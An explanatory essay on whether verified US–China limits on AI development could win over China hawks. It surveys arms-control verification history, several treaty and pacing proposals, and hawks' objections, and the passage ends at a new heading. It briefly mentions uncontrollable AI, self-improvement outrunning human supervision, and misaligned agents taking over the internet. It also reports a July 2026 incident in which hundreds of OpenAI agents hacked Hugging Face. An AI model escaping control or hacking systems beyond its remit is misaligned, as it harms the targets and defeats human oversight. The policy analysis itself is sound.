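# "Verify, don't trust": offering verified US–China AI agreements to China hawks

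## The dispute over AI limits between the United States and China

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Many analysts think the two countries must cooperate to manage risks such as major cyberattacks or an AI system that its makers can no longer control. They disagree about whether both countries should agree to limit the technology, and about how either could know that the other was complying. Some advocates of limits answer with the slogan "verify, don't trust", meaning that each side would check the other, much as American and Soviet inspectors checked each other's missile sites at the end of the Cold War. These advocates aim the slogan at hawks, the officials and commentators who judge AI policy mainly by whether it keeps the United States ahead of China.

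If Washington alone forbade its companies to train AI models above a certain size, a Chinese company could still build an uncontrollable system, and Americans would still suffer the consequences. Meanwhile, American companies would lose ground, and their complaints to Congress would become more persuasive every month. Beijing would face the same problem if it moved alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments may prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each has a reason to race whatever the other does, either to avoid falling behind or to take the lead.

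How well that model fits depends on how serious one thinks the danger is. A government that believes an uncontrollable system would ruin its own builder gains nothing by building it first. A country with a long lead could also slow down for a while and stay in front, but The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* describes China as only slightly behind at the cutting edge, which leaves the United States little room to do so. Politicians on both sides do reason as the model predicts. According to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), US President Donald Trump has argued that stricter regulation could let China overtake America, while a social media account with links to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks must wait until Washington shows that safety rules bind its own companies.

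The limits under discussion vary a lot in severity:

- A ban on certain uses leaves the technology alone and forbids particular applications, e.g., letting an AI system decide on a nuclear launch.
- A cap on training sets a ceiling on the compute that a developer may spend on one model. Compute means processing power, which engineers usually count in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips.
- A restriction on automated AI research slows the use of AI systems to design their own successors, because such a loop might outrun human supervision.
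- A pause stops work on the most capable models altogether, either for a fixed period or until developers meet some safety condition.

Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, has spoken of working with China towards "a speed limit on the rate of AI progress", though he said it would probably be very difficult. In practice, this could mean a training cap, a restriction on automated research, or both. Any of these measures becomes a shared-risk limit when both countries accept it because the danger threatens both. A training cap is easier to check, because a very large training run needs a building full of chips, whereas automated research may look from the outside like ordinary programming.

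### Two ways of describing the danger

In international relations scholarship, securitization means presenting an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. If the audience accepts the claim, a government can restrict trade, classify research or override normal procedure with much less opposition.

Public figures have presented AI as a security threat in two ways. In the rivalry framing, advanced AI is a security contest and the threat is the other country. Trump has said repeatedly that the nation that leads on AI "wins". Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, gave a Chinese version of this framing in September 2026, when he named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in an article about how AI could endanger China's political security and critical infrastructure. In the shared-danger framing, advanced AI threatens all countries, whoever builds it. Analysts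 in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warned that the race could take all of humanity "off a cliff". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University made a more modest version of the point to The Straits Times, saying that the two governments would not need to trust each other before setting up a system to warn each other of AI incidents, only to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities.

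The rivalry and shared-danger framings can both justify exceptional measures, but against different targets. People who see AI as a rivalry have a reason to keep advanced chips out of China, while those who see it as a shared danger have a reason to restrain their own country's companies as well, and perhaps to open them to foreign inspectors. This makes it awkward to offer limits to hawks, because an official who has told voters that China is the threat must then explain why a deal with China makes them safer.

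Many people warn about China while also arguing for cooperation with it. In his September essay calling for slower AI development, Amodei described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world and supported continued chip restrictions, but also argued that pacing the technology globally would require Chinese cooperation. This may be the most natural way to talk to a hawk. Beijing reacted badly to the essay. The Associated Press reported that the Foreign Ministry complained of "fearmongering" and the state-run Global Times of a "Cold War playbook". Beijing might have objected to any American proposal for a slowdown, so the reaction is weak evidence about the wording. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later combined the two messages in drier terms. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he presents talks with China as a guard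 against shared risks and says in the same speech that nobody should harbor illusions about the two countries' differences.

### Who counts as a hawk

Hawks all judge limits by their effect on the American lead, but they do not all object for the same reason. Some fear that China would cheat. David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, told Fox News that the comparison with the Soviet Union fails because nobody could verify whether China honored a commitment on AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said. Taken at face value, this objection is about a lack of verification tools, and better tools could in principle remove it.

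Others want the United States to keep its lead over China, and would want this even if China were completely honest. In September, Trump agreed with Chinese President Xi Jinping to set up an AI alert system, but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Proof that China was obeying a limit does not resolve this concern, because the limit could also slow the United States.

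A third group opposes regulation in general. Its members would dislike a training cap even if China did not exist, because they expect government rules to do more harm than the technology. They count as hawks here only insofar as they publicly cite the race with China, which is often the more persuasive argument.

These people are hard to tell apart, since anyone who dislikes a limit can say that it is unverifiable. The same problem arose in arms control. The foreword to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification, sponsored by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warned that disagreements about verification "often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all". A useful test is to ask what the objector would sign if inspection worked perfectly. One person may also hold several of these objections. Sacks also said that China had already rejected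 a slowdown, and that Washington should not "hand the whole ball game to China".

### What verification means

The Aerospace Corporation (2024) defines verification as the process of gathering and analyzing information to judge whether the parties to a treaty are complying with it. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report, distinguishes five components. The treaty text defines what counts as a violation. Monitoring systems collect data, and analysts sort and interpret them. Political leaders then decide whether the evidence, which will almost certainly contain gaps, amounts to a violation. Finally, they decide how to respond. Some Cold War skeptics expected the United States to catch the Soviets cheating and then do nothing, because it lacked either the will or the weapons to respond, so they saw little point in closer monitoring.

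Monitoring takes two main forms. National technical means are a state's own satellites, signals collection and other remote sensors, used to check treaty compliance without entering the other side's territory. On-site inspection is a visit by inspectors from the other party or an international body to a facility that the agreement covers. A state runs its satellites whether or not a treaty exists, but inspections require the host state's consent. The SIPRI book noted that even the remote methods caused friction, because the Cold War treaties specified minor items in great detail but never defined "national technical means".

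According to the same book, verification is meant to deter violations through a credible threat of discovery and to build confidence by demonstrating compliance. SIPRI cautioned that these two purposes can conflict.

In the 1970s American officials asked whether a treaty was "adequately" verifiable. Ronald Reagan's administration thought this standard too lax and spoke of "effective" verification instead. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, gave the classic statement of the new standard during the ratification debate over the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. He told senators that if the other side exceeded the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States would detect the violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit" (quoted from a Senate report in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*).

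Effective verification therefore tolerates some undetected cheating, provided that the cheating is too small to matter or comes to light early enough for a response. In a speech in December 1987, preserved in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Nitze conceded that the Soviets might hide a missile somewhere. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of ruling that out, and Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have such a right on American soil. But the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train crews on them or maintain their bases without giving themselves away, so a secret stockpile would decay into something of little military use. *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reports that Nitze told the Senate the same thing the following month.

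Later officials adjusted the standard but kept it. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that a good regime should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, calls the result the "Nitze-Baker standard" and considers it the closest thing to an official test anyone has offered. Gottemoeller (2010), in *The New START Treaty*, applied much the same test to an arms treaty with Russia more than two decades after Nitze. The Congressional Research Service gives less weight to the distinction between "adequate" and "effective" verification. In its account, Reagan's officials meant to catch militarily trivial violations too, because these were politically damaging, but in practice the two standards looked quite similar, especially when officials were defending a treaty before the Senate.

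The weakness of this standard is that people disagree about what counts as "militarily significant". In the 1980s the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, a conservative critique of earlier arms control, listed missile-tracking radar among the most serious Soviet violations. Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, agreed that the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk plainly broke the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, but denied that it was militarily significant. Better satellites would not have settled that disagreement, since both sides accepted that the violations were real. Ford adds that the threshold depends on the situation. Thirty secret warheads hardly matter to a country that already faces hundreds, but even one matters enormously in a world that has abolished them. Anyone who applies the standard to AI will have to say how large a secret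 training run, or how many months of hidden progress, would be significant.

### From "trust, but verify" to "verify, don't trust"

Reagan took his motto, "trust, but verify," from a rhyming Russian proverb, *doveryai, no proveryai*. Suzanne Massie, a historian of Russia, taught it to him, according to The World (2014). Her book on Russian culture had caught his attention, and the two met privately from January 1984 until 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *President Is a Proverb-ial Storyteller With Russians* suggested that she may have learned it from Dmitri Shagin, a young Leningrad dissident. Reagan's most famous use of the proverb was in his *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (Reagan, 1987). Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev interrupted to say that Reagan repeated it at every meeting, and Reagan replied, "I like it." The Los Angeles Times credited the phrase with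 doing much to placate conservatives who had deep reservations about the treaty. Today's advocates of AI limits hope verification will similarly reassure China hawks.

"Trust, but verify" lets a president be courteous to his counterpart while still inspecting the other side's weapons. Under their slogan, "Verify, don't trust," a hawk would assume that Beijing will cheat whenever it benefits from doing so, and would sign only if the United States could catch the cheating in time. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because Nitze's standard already presumed a partner who might cheat. But the new wording makes an imperfectly verified deal harder to defend. In 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld defended a nuclear treaty with no verification provisions by telling senators that neither side had any interest in evading it. Someone who has promised a deal that rests on verification alone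 cannot easily make that argument when verification proves patchy, and the Congressional Research Service states that no treaty is fully verifiable. The slogan can also backfire, because Sacks, in his remark on Fox News, accepts that there is no trust but denies that there is any means of verification. If he is right about verification, the slogan becomes an argument against signing any agreement.

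In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and calls for independent safety evaluations and common global standards grew. Meanwhile, relations between the two countries were worsening. On September 8 three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to extract the output of American models, probably with Beijing's knowledge. China called the charge groundless. Amodei's essay appeared four days later. By the end of the month Trump and Xi had agreed on an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI accidents or attacks. In November Bessent said he also expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Neither step restricts the AI systems that either country may build.

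## What the verify-first proposals ask for

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would go further than an incident channel and limit AI development in both countries. Their authors assume that Washington and Beijing will go on distrusting each other, so they make checking, not trust, the basis of an agreement. That makes their proposals verify-first, but they disagree about when the checking has to work:

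- **Inspection in the deal.** The two governments sign a limit, and the treaty itself creates the inspectors. The limit can start with whatever methods exist at the time.
- **Proof before the deal.** Nobody slows down until checking works, so the limit has no date.
- **Research before the deal.** Governments and companies build the tools now without committing to any limit, so that they could agree on one quickly later.

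A hawk who accepts inspection in the deal has probably agreed to let Chinese inspectors into American data centers, which is very different from agreeing to a budget for research before the deal.

### Inspection in the deal

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organization, drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They fear that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would lead to human extinction. Their treaty would postpone ASI until someone knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

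The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would require neither. Companies had already trained models above the proposed ceiling by 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. The treaty would prohibit anyone from repeating those runs but would let people keep using existing models.

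Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes, and they think setting the ceiling too high would be much worse than setting it too low. Algorithms also get more capability from the same compute each year, so a model trained at the ceiling years from now could be much stronger than one trained there today. The draft therefore restricts research into frontier AI algorithms. It also restricts research that would undermine verification. Inspectors would check compliance with these research restrictions through interviews, whistleblowers and other means, which seems much less reliable than counting chips.

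To enforce the training ceiling, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) An H100 performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and perhaps half that in practice, so 16 of them would need roughly four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only two weeks to reach 10²². A cheater with a small hidden cluster could therefore easily evade the monitoring rule but would struggle to break the ban. Nitze's standard for the INF Treaty also tolerated small violations.

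The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council, as its first members. Each would also continue to check the other independently, with its intelligence agencies using supply chain records, power consumption and whistleblowers to search for hidden chips. The draft also provides for challenge inspections, which are visits to sites that one party finds suspicious. The United States was reluctant to accept similar inspections in the 1980s.

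Scher and colleagues propose a limit that would take effect before better technology is ready. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips while the signatories developed tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips themselves. These mechanisms would later permit fewer inspections and a wider range of uses. The proposal also includes a version that builds up in stages from the present situation to the full agreement.

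Supporters of these proposals want to move quickly, partly because they expect verification to get harder. If more countries learn to make AI chips, or if AI systems start to speed up AI research, secret projects will become more difficult to find. People who want to wait for better tools usually assume verification will get easier. Detection methods may improve while hiding places multiply, in which case it matters which happens faster.

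All this requires the leaders of both countries to believe, fairly soon, that ASI could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the treaty, and that people who worry more about war or mass unemployment might support it too. They admit that the political will does not exist yet, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that the United States would give up its technological lead. The draft offers a lot to a hawk who mainly fears Chinese cheating, but almost nothing to one who wants to keep the lead, which the United States would lose even if the verification worked perfectly. The second hawk would have to change his mind about the danger of ASI before he could support the treaty.

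### Proof before the deal

Anthropic took a more guarded position in its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*. The report is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors at an increasing pace. Fudan University describes it as a public call for a global pause in the development of frontier models, the most capable AI models. Anthropic offered to slow down or pause only if other developers did the same and everyone could verify it.

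The condition that nobody moves until everyone is satisfied is easy to defend as a way out of the prisoner's dilemma, but it lets the most skeptical participant decide when a limit begins. Participants who applied Nitze's test could accept some gaps in the evidence, but if they required certainty, the limit would never begin.

According to Fudan University's account, Anthropic's analysts believe that once AI systems can develop their successors autonomously, progress could outpace governments' ability to respond and close the window for intervening. Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry (Amodei 2026). If reliable verification takes five years to develop and fully automated AI research takes two, the pledge would never come into force, even though nobody had broken it.

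For the offer to have any effect, Anthropic had to persuade its American competitors and the Chinese government to accept monitoring before AI research became fully automated. It was badly placed to persuade Beijing. The Council on Foreign Relations cited a report that Anthropic had embedded half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, "presumably against China and Iran". Shortly after the pledge, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models.

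American hawks, by contrast, had little reason to oppose the pledge. If Sacks is right that nobody can verify Chinese compliance, the condition will never be met and the United States will never have to slow down. A hawk's acceptance of the pledge would therefore be weak evidence that he would support an actual limit.

### Research before the deal

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, counts more than 1,300 signatories. They asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted tools that could show whether a slowdown was really happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Applying the rules to everyone at once would spare any one company or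 country from having to go first.

Asking for the capacity to slow down is easier than asking for a slowdown, because people who think the government should never use that capacity can sign the same letter as people who think it should use it immediately.

The Institute for Progress then proposed 23 policies in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Its researchers, Fist, Khan and colleagues, write that they do not know whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, and they worry that governments would regulate badly. But they also worry about doing nothing, partly because public anger at AI could lead to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centers. So they looked for policies that would have only small drawbacks, or be useful anyway, even if automated AI research turned out to be harmless. The policies also had to avoid putting cautious companies and countries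 at a disadvantage.

Several of these policies concern a deal with China. The United States would develop verification technology faster so that "mutually distrustful parties" could reach agreements. It would use its existing AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Countries with national AI institutes would work together on guidelines and the technical capacity to verify. At the same time, Fist and colleagues want to extend the American lead over China to allow more time for managing risks and to give Washington more leverage in negotiations.

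Hawks can support nearly all of this without changing their minds about China. Members of Congress and executive branch officials need only believe that having the option of a deal is worth the effort. Fist and colleagues think their preferred form of pacing will be impossible without preparation, so officials and members would have to act now.

That form of pacing is fairly mild. The government would define thresholds at which automated AI research probably poses severe risks. If AI crossed a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Another country could find this shift harder to verify than a cap on training, because inspectors would have to know what a company's researchers and AI systems were working on, as well as how many chips the company had.

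Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, makes the most explicit appeal to Reagan. It builds verification equipment, so it has a commercial interest in verification. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* quotes "Trust, but verify" and argues that verification technology made nuclear cooperation possible. It cites Project Vela, an American program to detect nuclear tests, and the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. It suggests that similar tools could let the United States and China pace AI development without naive trust.

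Amodo gives examples of what a country or company might want to prove: that its chips are only running finished models and not training new ones, that the model in use is the one that passed certain safety tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Some tools would help with several of these claims, but others suit only one, and Amodo asks governments and companies to say which claims matter most.

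This request points to a limit on how far research can get ahead of diplomacy. Engineers could spend years building a good detector for secret training runs, only for the two governments to decide to restrict automated research instead. Talking to Beijing about guidelines while preparing the tools, as the Institute for Progress recommends, would reduce that risk. It would not remove a political risk that seems more serious to both me-too and sincere supporters, which is that an official can fund verification research every year and announce every year that the tools are not ready. None of these proposals specifies who would decide when the tools are ready.

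### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay draws on all three versions. He wants AI companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, and he proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

In the first step, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei calls this the key step in making any slowdown verifiable, and compares it to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He adds in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that such evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

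The comparison with banks is imperfect. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, the policy professional Aditya Sinha points out that bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas the AI company would invite and contract its own evaluators and keep a narrow power to redact. American regulators might accept that, but Beijing would probably not trust American evaluators under contract to an American company, and a hawk would surely reject the same arrangement in China.

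The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help, because competitors who agree to slow down together may violate antitrust law. This step doesn't require China's consent, but Amodei writes that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, since otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*).

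The lead thus takes the place of verification, because American companies that are a year ahead can slow down by up to a year without knowing what China is doing. To slow down for longer, they need a deal or a bigger lead. Amodei would enlarge the lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and tightening security at AI companies.

The US lead is probably not long enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. But Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If that is still roughly right, most of the extra time Amodei wants would have to come from an agreement with China or from very effective chip controls. The lead is also hard to measure, which makes it hard for companies to know how long they can safely slow down. Bauschard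 (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the lead refers to, and notes that one country could have the better model while the other has AI running in more of its factories.

### Four levels of agreement with China

Amodei's third step is for the United States and other democracies to seek what coordination they can with authoritarian governments, taking into account how hard it is to verify compliance. Sinha, writing in The New Indian Express, describes the plan as having four ascending levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

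Amodei treats the lowest level as achievable soon. *Silly* (2026), a post on the blog A Plebe's Site, quotes a report that he hoped Trump and Xi would agree on a bioweapons ban at their September meeting. He thought the speed limit was further off, and said the military incentives to keep going made it difficult. The bioweapons ban requires the smallest concession from a hawk, since neither country gives up any AI progress it wants.

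The speed limit is the third level, just below a full pause. It would restrict recursive self-improvement. Amodei models it on SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of 1969 to 1979, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their long-range missile forces. Sinha objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement. From outside, a data center training its own successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. Amodei concedes that companies might game limits on inputs such as compute, but in Sinha's view he never admits that his speed limit needs a "speedometer nobody has built".

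SALT is also a strange precedent to offer hawks. Its agreements relied on national technical means and gave neither side a right to inspect the other's missile sites, and Reagan's officials later rejected that verification standard. The first SALT agreements took two and a half years to negotiate, which may be too slow if, as Amodei fears, a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

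Sinha also asks whether verification addresses the right problem. He draws on researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, who modeled a two-player race. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. In some cases, both players prefer to pause but each fears the other will cheat, and inspection is the obvious remedy. In others, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. Inspection then helps only if the leader can detect the sprint early enough to make it pointless.

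Sinha thinks Amodei assumes the second situation. In the model, the way out is for the laggard to come to see a catastrophe as worse, which cutting its chip supply does not achieve. Yet by Sinha's count, Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. If the model is right, Amodei has to convince Chinese leaders that uncontrolled AI endangers them too, and his description of China as a grave danger seems unlikely to help.

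It may not help in the West either. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser's letter to The Straits Times, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats. The writer acknowledges that the study covered the public, not the leaders who would negotiate. Still, the study suggests that language chosen to reassure hawks could make a deal less popular with the rest of the public.

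### The speed limit becomes a domestic rule

On November 30 Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which is mainly about American law and proposes five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits, so that AI systems do not entirely take over the design of their successors, and would pace frontier development more generally. He still wants Washington to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", and he welcomes the incident channel.

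According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The company is also delaying the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks.

This partly answers Sinha's objection. Even if nobody can measure the rate of self-improvement, an evaluator working inside a company may be able to check when its engineers first use a new model for AI research. But satellites can't detect this, so the same rule could bind China only if Chinese companies let in evaluators whom Americans trusted.

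Amodei also writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Yet his company had offered in June to pause under certain conditions, and in September he had put a full pause at the top of his four levels. These positions are consistent if he thinks the conditions for a pause will not be met in practice, but in that case the June offer meant less than it appeared to.

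Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, notes that Amodei says little about international coordination, and infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, disagrees. He thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would also reverse the usual order by having the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show Beijing that it was serious, and then negotiate. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Washington would therefore act before it could verify anything, which most hawks refuse to do.

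### Pitches to Trump

Some advocates have tried to bypass the hawks by addressing Trump directly. In *The AI Deal of the Century?* (RealClearWire, July 2025), the independent AI safety researcher Jason Hausenloy urges Trump to make a deal with China against superintelligence. He appeals to Trump's record as a dealmaker and his hopes for a Nobel Peace Prize, and warns that the winner of an uncontrolled race might be neither America nor China "but the AI systems themselves".

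Hausenloy borrows a distinction from Mark Beall, a former AI policy official who had recently testified to Congress that there are two AI races. Hausenloy wants the United States to compete hard in the race for commercial AI, make more chips at home and protect its trade secrets. He also wants it to ensure that nobody wins the race for superintelligence. This lets a conservative support a shared-risk limit without giving up the rivalry with China in drones or drug discovery. But the same chips and much of the same research serve both races, so somebody would still have to draw the line between them and check that China respected it.

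Hausenloy proposes to find large data centers by their power consumption and to put location trackers on all AI chips. He suggests that Trump could threaten cyberattacks on any data center that broke the rules. The United States could therefore act without China's permission. This method is quite unlike Reagan's, and Hausenloy mentions neither Reagan nor inspectors. But power consumption shows only that a data center exists and how heavily it is used. Before ordering an attack, Trump would need to know that the machines inside were training a superintelligence, and he might be able to learn that only from an inspector.

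Hausenloy needs to persuade only Trump, and he suggests doing so within Trump's current term, citing a forecast that human-level AI could arrive by then and superintelligence soon after. He expects hawks to object, and recalls Senator Ted Cruz's remark that he would rather be turned into American paperclips than Chinese ones. He advises Trump to dismiss the hawks, as he says Trump dismissed those who wanted endless confrontation with Iran.

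## What hawks object to and which objections inspection answers

Advocates of verified limits rarely spell out their pitch to hawks, but it amounts to this argument:

1. Hawks refuse limits on AI because they expect China to cheat.
2. Inspection would expose the cheating.
3. So hawks can accept limits that come with inspection.

The conclusion follows from these two premises only if three other conditions hold. Hawks must have no other objection that would still lead them to refuse once they no longer fear cheating. Being exposed must leave the cheater worse off. And the inspections themselves must not give hawks a new reason to refuse.

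Technical work on verification mostly supports the second premise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) holds that verification lets countries coordinate even when they deeply distrust each other. But it assumes that the major powers already want to coordinate and have political will like that of the United States after 9/11. This is a reasonable assumption for a technical report, but the pitch to hawks is supposed to produce that political will.

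Hawks' statements from 2026 allow a rough test of the first premise. Sacks made his case mostly in television interviews. Shortly before Trump's summit with Xi in May, McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argued for "maximum pressure" on Beijing. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, had led AI policy toward China in Biden's National Security Council and worked on arms control with Russia in Trump's first term. *AI Dialogue with China*, published the week before the summit by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, advised Washington to talk but sign nothing. Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), written for the National Institute for Public Policy, made the most sweeping case in July. These texts are too few to show how common each objection is, but they show whether hawks object to anything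 besides cheating.

### Cheating

All of them object that China would cheat. Dodge and Hochberg write that Beijing wants AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. Inspection answers this objection better than it answers the others, because foreign inspectors could do in China some of what courts do in the United States.

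R Street gives the example of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. The countries that complied did not expect this. But the convention had no inspectors, so the example shows how an unverified agreement can fail and gives little evidence about verified ones.

The trouble for the pitch is that these authors also deny that inspection could work. McGuire calls any agreement "impossible to verify" and does not explain why. R Street says that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, since the size of a model is a poor guide to its abilities. Dodge and Hochberg point out that one model can draft a legal brief in the morning, write phishing emails at noon and help design proteins in the evening, without any change that an inspector could count. (By their own note, Anthropic's Claude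 largely wrote the part of the article in which this example appears.)

Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on a kind of verification. They want strict export controls on chips, cloud access and chipmaking tools, and they concede that nobody enforces the existing controls rigorously enough. Enforcing them would require finding out where the chips are and who is using them, and most inspection proposals begin with the same task.

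Sacks sounded much more confident about this in 2025. At an Amazon Web Services event in Washington on June 10 (Nextgov, *Trump's AI and Crypto Czar touts AI policy*, 2025), he said of American AI chips, "It's very easy to basically verify that they're where they're supposed to be" (PC Gamer, *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun*). He was talking about smuggling, not a treaty, and he played down the risk on the grounds that the chips sit in server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons. *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled* (Alper, 2025) reports that he also worried that heavy regulation would cede the market to China.

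This does not strictly contradict his 2026 statement on Fox News that "we can't verify". Someone who knows which building a rack is in still doesn't know what it is computing, and American export records do not cover chips that China makes itself. But if he was right in 2025, part of an inspector's job is easy. He may have been too optimistic that year, though. Dodge and Hochberg cite a case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misstating the destination of servers with restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services, which doesn't require moving any racks. In both years, his view of verification supported putting fewer restrictions on American companies.

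### The lead

McGuire estimates that China is about eight months behind the United States. He thinks a smaller gap would let Beijing threaten American security and take business from American companies, and he wants tighter export controls to widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. Dodge and Hochberg write that China gains from any general slowdown because it is behind, and that the United States can plausibly stay ahead only by going "as quickly as possible." R Street warns that other nations could catch up if the United States limited its own firms.

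Inspection answers part of this objection. Dodge and Hochberg picture China speeding up while everyone else slows down, which is a form of cheating. If inspectors could confirm that China had slowed down too, the gap might stay roughly the same. That would satisfy a hawk who wants to keep the current lead, but not one who wants to widen it.

Inspection also does little about a country that leaves openly. R Street's example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the tonnage of battleships. Japan left the treaty system in 1934 and began building without limits, after the other navies had spent years planning around the caps. Inspectors can tell the remaining parties how far ahead a departing country is, but those parties still need the means to catch up. An AI treaty could help by letting them keep their chips and engineers ready, though this would also make it easier for any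 party to break out of the treaty.

### Secrets

Dodge and Hochberg think that the dishonest party tends to learn more from arms control than the honest one, and that proprietary AI models make effective verification impossible. This objection gets stronger as inspection gets more thorough, because an inspector who can see a company's code and training data can check a great deal but can also take home information a spy would want.

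Other kinds of arms control have the same problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) cites research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. A tool that confirmed one fact about a data center and revealed nothing else would ease this conflict. Until such tools exist, an advocate who promises hawks tougher inspections in China is also promising tougher inspections in the United States, unless Beijing agrees to be the only one inspected.

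McGuire's related worry is that China uses safety talks to get American technology. As evidence, he says that the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 dialogue, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. This looks more like bargaining than spying, since a government hoping to learn secrets from American engineers would probably have sent its own engineers. Washington could address this worry without inspectors by refusing to discuss export controls, as McGuire recommends.

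### Regulation

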